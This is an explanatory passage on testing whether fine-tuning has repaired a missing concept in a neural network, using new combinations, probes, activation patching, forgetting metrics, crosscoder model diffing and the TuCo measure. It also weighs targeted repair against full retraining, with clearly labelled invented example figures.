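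If a network has unconnected copies of a concept for different contexts, it learns the repair examples easily but improves only in the context they cover. A developer could test for this by teaching it who Ann's friend is in English and then asking in Swahili. Activation patching between the two contexts can show whether the later layers can use one representation in place of the other. If they can't, swapping representations between contexts during training, as Geiger and colleagues did with digits in different positions, is more promising than adding examples in one context.

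Neither a higher learning rate nor merging copies can solve the problem of having too few layers. If the bridge entity appears too late, as in the failures Biran and colleagues studied, copying its activation back to an earlier layer (back-patching) can correct the answer without training. A corrected answer would show that the model has a usable representation of Ben and lacks only the layers to process it. The developer can then try retraining the upper layers, as Zhang and colleagues did.

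A network can also have more than one of these problems, or none of them. In the study by Karmim and colleagues, stiff weights are an unlikely cause because full fine-tuning changed the model so much. However, the researchers did not look inside the model to see whether the friend was absent, late or unused. The syntactic pattern in BERT may have remained absent because another strategy had made it less useful. In that case, the developer would need to find examples on which the other strategy fails.

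## Checking a repair and weighing it against full retraining

A repaired model usually does well on examples like those in the repair data. It may have learned the missing concept, but it may have only memorised answers or encoded the concept without using it. It may also have lost other abilities, or the repair may disappear during the next round of training. Each of these problems needs its own test. It makes sense to check first that the repair works, because the side effects of a failed repair hardly matter.

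### New combinations

The developer starts by testing the model on composite questions whose combinations did not appear in the repair data. The answers should not appear there either, because a model may simply repeat a word it has recently learned to produce.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that a standard benchmark hides this problem. Shi fine-tuned language models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-hop questions. Some questions use the new fact as an intermediate step, such as asking who is the head of state of the person's country. In others, the new fact is the last step, so the answer is "Japan". For Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 benchmark cases ended in the new fact.

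The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with LEGIBLE, Shi's method, and with CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model. The last two columns give the share of facts that the original model had right and the updated model still has right. Related facts concern the same relation, such as other people's citizenship.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole benchmark | Questions that pass through the new fact | Related facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
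|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71% | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 75% | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 83% | 71% | 66% | 92% |

CaKE outperformed ordinary fine-tuning across the full benchmark only because of questions whose answers were in its training text. The original model, using its old facts, correctly answered 54% of the questions in the third column, so 54% is a fairer target for a repair than 100%.

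The new combinations should also cover different cases of the concept. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model on games without check and then taught it 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. In new positions with a knight check, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 0.39 to 0.35. If the model had been tested only on knight checks, it would have seemed to have learned to respond to check in general.

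### A new probe and new patches

The developer also trains a new probe on the repaired model and repeats the patching test, because correct answers to new questions don't show that the model uses the intended concept. The old probe is unreliable here because the repair may have moved the concept to another direction. If the repair used an auxiliary loss, the head from that training is also unreliable, because training adjusted the network to suit that head.

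Shi's fine-tuned models show why both steps are useful. Shi measured the distance between the activation at the words describing the person's country and the original model's activation at "Japan" in a neutral sentence, with 0 being a perfect match. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second hop finishes using this information, the distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning, 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. The fine-tuned models could state the new country, but their representation of it in the two-hop question had not moved towards Japan.

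When Shi inserted the "Japan" activation at that position, accuracy rose from 21–28% to between 35% and 55%, depending on the model. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second step still worked, so the fault was in the representation it received.

LEGIBLE trains this representation directly. It adds one loss that pulls the activation at the description of the country towards the "Japan" activation, and another that keeps the activations for other people where they were. The distance fell to 0.16. Shi also ran the patch in reverse on models repaired this way. Restoring the old country lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%, so most of the correct answers depended on the repaired representation. The reverse patch is the better test of a finished repair because it can show that the model relies on the concept, not just that the concept would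 help.

Balesni and colleagues' added loss had failed, but LEGIBLE's case was easier because the model already knew Japan's head of state and only the first fact was new.

### Lost answers

The developer checks for collateral damage by comparing the models on old sub-skills, unrelated tasks and facts related to the repaired one. The related facts are easy to overlook and may be damaged most. In the table above, ordinary fine-tuning lost 58% of the related facts and 17% of the unrelated ones. Even LEGIBLE lost a third of the related facts, which would be unacceptable in most products.

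Average accuracy can hide such losses. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) separates the number of answers gained, G, from the number lost, L, among N questions:

change in accuracy = 100 · (G − L) / N

forgetting = L / (number of answers that were right before)

Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of 1,000 questions unrelated to the repair. After the repair, it gets 60 of the other 300 right but misses 50 of the original 700. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, even though the model now misses about 7% of the questions it used to answer correctly.

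Some of those losses may be lucky guesses that didn't recur. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates their share for multiple-choice questions with k options, assuming that guesses before and after are independent:

losses by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) · (1 − accuracy after)

With four options, this gives 0.30/3 · 0.29 = 0.029, or 29 of the 1,000 questions. That leaves only about 21 of the 50 lost answers as evidence of real damage.

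### Further training

The model's next update may also undo a repair. The developer can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on unrelated data and rerunning the earlier tests. There is reason to expect this problem, because a few training steps removed the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found.

The closest evidence concerns edits to single facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), later fine-tuning on unrelated data reduced the success of edits by an average of 38% when it changed all the weights, 29% with LoRA and 30% with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. A few edits that initially failed began to work after the unrelated training, so here too it helps to track individual answers as well as the average.

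*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a control: tracking facts the model already knew alongside the edited ones during further training. If the model loses both equally, the further training is destructive in general, but if it loses only the edited facts, the repair is fragile. The study used several kinds of further training, including ordinary text and other facts in the same format as the edits. A developer testing a repair would use whatever the next update is likely to contain.

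### Comparing the two models with a crosscoder

All these tests look for effects that the developer has thought of. Model diffing compares the representations before and after fine-tuning more broadly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for this, the crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. For each input, it computes one list of feature strengths f and uses it to rebuild the activations of both models:

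h_before ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

h_after ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

Feature j has the direction bⱼ in the model before fine-tuning and aⱼ in the model after it. The relative length

R = |aⱼ| / (|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)

is about 0.5 if both models have the feature and close to 1 if only the later model does. After a repair, a feature with R close to 1 that is active whenever the text refers to Ben, even as "Ann's friend", would suggest that fine-tuning had created the concept.

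Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. The researchers called the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many apparently new features were artefacts. To keep the number of active features low, the original crosscoder paid a penalty of fⱼ · (|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|) for each feature, which can go wrong in two ways:

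- Complete shrinkage: if a concept is present in both models but weaker in the earlier one, the penalty can push bⱼ to zero, so the concept looks new.
- Latent decoupling: the crosscoder can represent a shared concept with separate features for each model. If all the directions have length 1 and the strengths are 1, one shared feature costs 1 + 1 = 2, and two exclusive features cost 2 as well, so the penalty doesn't favour the correct description.

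The corrected method, BatchTopK, replaces this penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, so splitting a concept uses up two of the allowed features instead of one. Minder and colleagues also devised a check called latent scaling. For each apparently new feature, they calculated the multiple β of the feature that best fits each model's activations, then the ratio β_before / β_after. A ratio near 0 means the earlier model lacked the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models had it equally.

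They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had classed as exclusive to the chat model failed the check, while most of the exclusive features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. To test whether the features mattered, they took 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder, added either the more exclusive half or the other half to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Adding the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a response, and adding the other half closed 6%.

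Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the corrected method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts. A crosscoder therefore can't show whether a repair added a missing concept or activated a latent one.

A crosscoder may also overlook a small repair. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations, while an exclusive feature helps with only one model's, so a crosscoder with limited room for features favours shared ones. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a loss on the difference between the two models' activations. This version found features that controlled the new behaviour in all ten models with deliberately narrow fine-tuning, whereas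 BatchTopK crosscoders did so in at most five. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical models, all relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences.

They also added the directions they found to the original models. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but accepted it with the direction added. Kassem and colleagues use this test to look for latent capabilities. The test shows that the original model's later layers could respond to the direction, but its earlier layers may never have produced it.

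Comparing a repaired model with a fully retrained one is harder, because the two don't share starting weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoder diffing to models with different architectures by reserving some features for each model, so this comparison should be possible.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one response

A crosscoder describes differences over many texts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a measure for a single prompt, the tuning contribution. It requires both the original and the fine-tuned model:

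1. Run the prompt through the fine-tuned model.
2. At each layer, give the same incoming activations to the original model's version of that layer. Its output is the pretraining component, P.
3. Subtract P from the output of the fine-tuned layer. The difference is the fine-tuning component, F.
4. Add up P and F over all layers at the last token, and compute

TuCo = |sum of F| / (|sum of P| + |sum of F|)

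The bars mean the sum of the absolute values. If the totals are 90 for P and 10 for F, TuCo is 0.1.

As expected, TuCo was higher for chat prompts than for web text. It separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models, and 0.63 in the ninth. Multiplying the component F by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 also changed the opinions the models expressed, so F affects behaviour.

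TuCo can detect changes that a comparison of final outputs misses. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added refusals, the difference between the two models' final activations shrank at first, while TuCo grew.

After a repair, a developer could compare TuCo on two-hop questions with TuCo on unrelated ones. Similar values would suggest that the repair affects everything the model does. But TuCo measures only the size of fine-tuning's contribution, so a model that identifies Ben and one that has memorised 3 May could have the same TuCo. Nuti and colleagues used it to study attacks on safety training, and its usefulness for judging repairs is untested.

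### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model answers single questions about friends and birthdays but fails on two-hop questions, which combine the two. One team repairs it with an auxiliary loss and some two-hop questions. Another trains the same design from random weights, with two-hop questions mixed into the original data. With ten possible friends, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The patching test replaces the activation at "friend" with one from a question about someone else's friend.

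| Test | Before repair | After repair | After full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions in the repair data | 12% | 97% | 95% |
| New combinations | 11% | 78% | 86% |
| New probe for the friend | 11% | 88% | 93% |
| Answers that change to match the patched-in friend | 4% | 71% | 84% |
| Single questions | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Unrelated tasks, average accuracy | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Unrelated answers lost, after correction for chance | – | 4% | 9% |
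| New combinations after a round of unrelated training | 11% | 61% | 83% |

Suppose the developer decided before seeing the results to accept a repair if it scored at least 75% on new combinations and at least 60% in the patching test, lost at most 5% of unrelated answers, and fell by at most 10 points after unrelated training.

The repair meets all but the last of these conditions. The drop from 97% to 78% suggests that the model memorised some of the repair data, but the patching result shows that most answers depend on the friend. But after unrelated training, accuracy falls by 17 points, a quarter of the repair's gain. Full retraining is more stable but loses more of the old answers, because a model trained from new random weights makes different mistakes.

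The developer can use the repaired model as it stands but shouldn't train it further without precautions. The next step would be to mix some of the repair examples into later training and repeat the last test. If accuracy still fell by more than 10 points, full retraining would be easier to justify. Its 8-point advantage on new combinations would not justify it alone, unless the developer was going to retrain the model anyway.

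### Comparing the costs

Repair and full retraining both take work beyond the training itself. Finding the gap takes about the same effort either way, because retraining on unchanged data may reproduce the gap. Both options also need examples of the missing concept. A repair usually needs fewer, but an auxiliary loss also requires labels for the concept itself.

Regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken anything that used to work, can take more work than the repair. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net change in accuracy. Out of ten old cases, one update gets one wrong that used to be right, and the other gets three wrong that used to be right. Each repair needs a new round of tests, whereas one retraining run can address many gaps together.

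Suppose, using invented numbers, that each gap takes 3 units of work for the search, 1 for the examples and labels, 1 for the fine-tuning and 5 for the regression tests. Repairing n gaps one at a time then takes 10n units. Full retraining takes 100 units plus 8 for a more thorough round of tests, and each gap still needs 4 for the search, examples and labels, so the total is 108 + 4n. The two totals are equal at 18 gaps. Testing is half the work of each repair, so repairing several gaps before testing would make this break-even number much higher.

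Unnoticed gaps are harder to account for. A repair leaves them unchanged. If one failure came from a lack of variety in the original data, there are probably others. Retraining on broader data might close some of them, but it might also create new ones that the developer's existing tests don't cover.

### Repair and retraining on the same gap

Few studies have directly compared targeted repair with full retraining, though Marosi and Antal come closest. They trained chess models on games that included checks but excluded the replies to check from the loss, so the models saw these moves without learning to predict them. They then restored the replies to the loss and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Models repaired at the end of their original training needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed from random weights. Including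 the 50 steps that prepared the training algorithm, the figure was 3.1–7.5%.

To check that this saving was specific to the withheld skill, Marosi and Antal also taught the models an artificial rule that swapped the labels of the moves. Models starting from random weights needed about as many tokens to learn this rule as the real one, but the trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the artificial rule. The rest of their training had therefore prepared them for replying to check in particular, and the further that training had progressed, the fewer tokens they needed to learn the missing skill.

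*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives a similar result for reinforcement learning from a simplified mathematical model, in which fine-tuning becomes exponentially faster as the AI model's initial skills improve.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model pretrained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems had not learned to correct errors. LoRA failed to teach it this skill, and training all the weights worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining, so repair saved almost no training compared with full retraining. Error-free text may prepare a model less well for correcting errors than ordinary chess moves do for escaping check, but nobody has compared the two with the same method.

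*ExT* (2025) compared three ways of teaching a simulated excavator to dump its load. A model pretrained on digging and moving the arm learned to dump from 1,000 demonstrations, with some of the old tasks mixed in to prevent forgetting. A new model failed with the same 1,000. Models that had the full set of 150,000 dumping demonstrations from the start performed best overall, slightly ahead of the repaired model.

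In these studies, the models lacked a whole skill, and the researchers compared how well the models performed, not whether they used an intermediate concept that had been diagnosed as missing. In the two-hop experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the repaired and newly trained models also had different architectures.

A proper comparison would start from one network with a diagnosed gap and make three versions of it: one repaired, one trained from random weights on data that include the missing concept, and one given as much extra training as the repair but only on the original data. The third version would show how much of the improvement comes from training longer. Researchers would run all three through the tests above from several random starting points, and would count the time and compute spent on the search. They could also plant a second gap without telling the people doing the repair,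 and count how often each approach closed it by accident.
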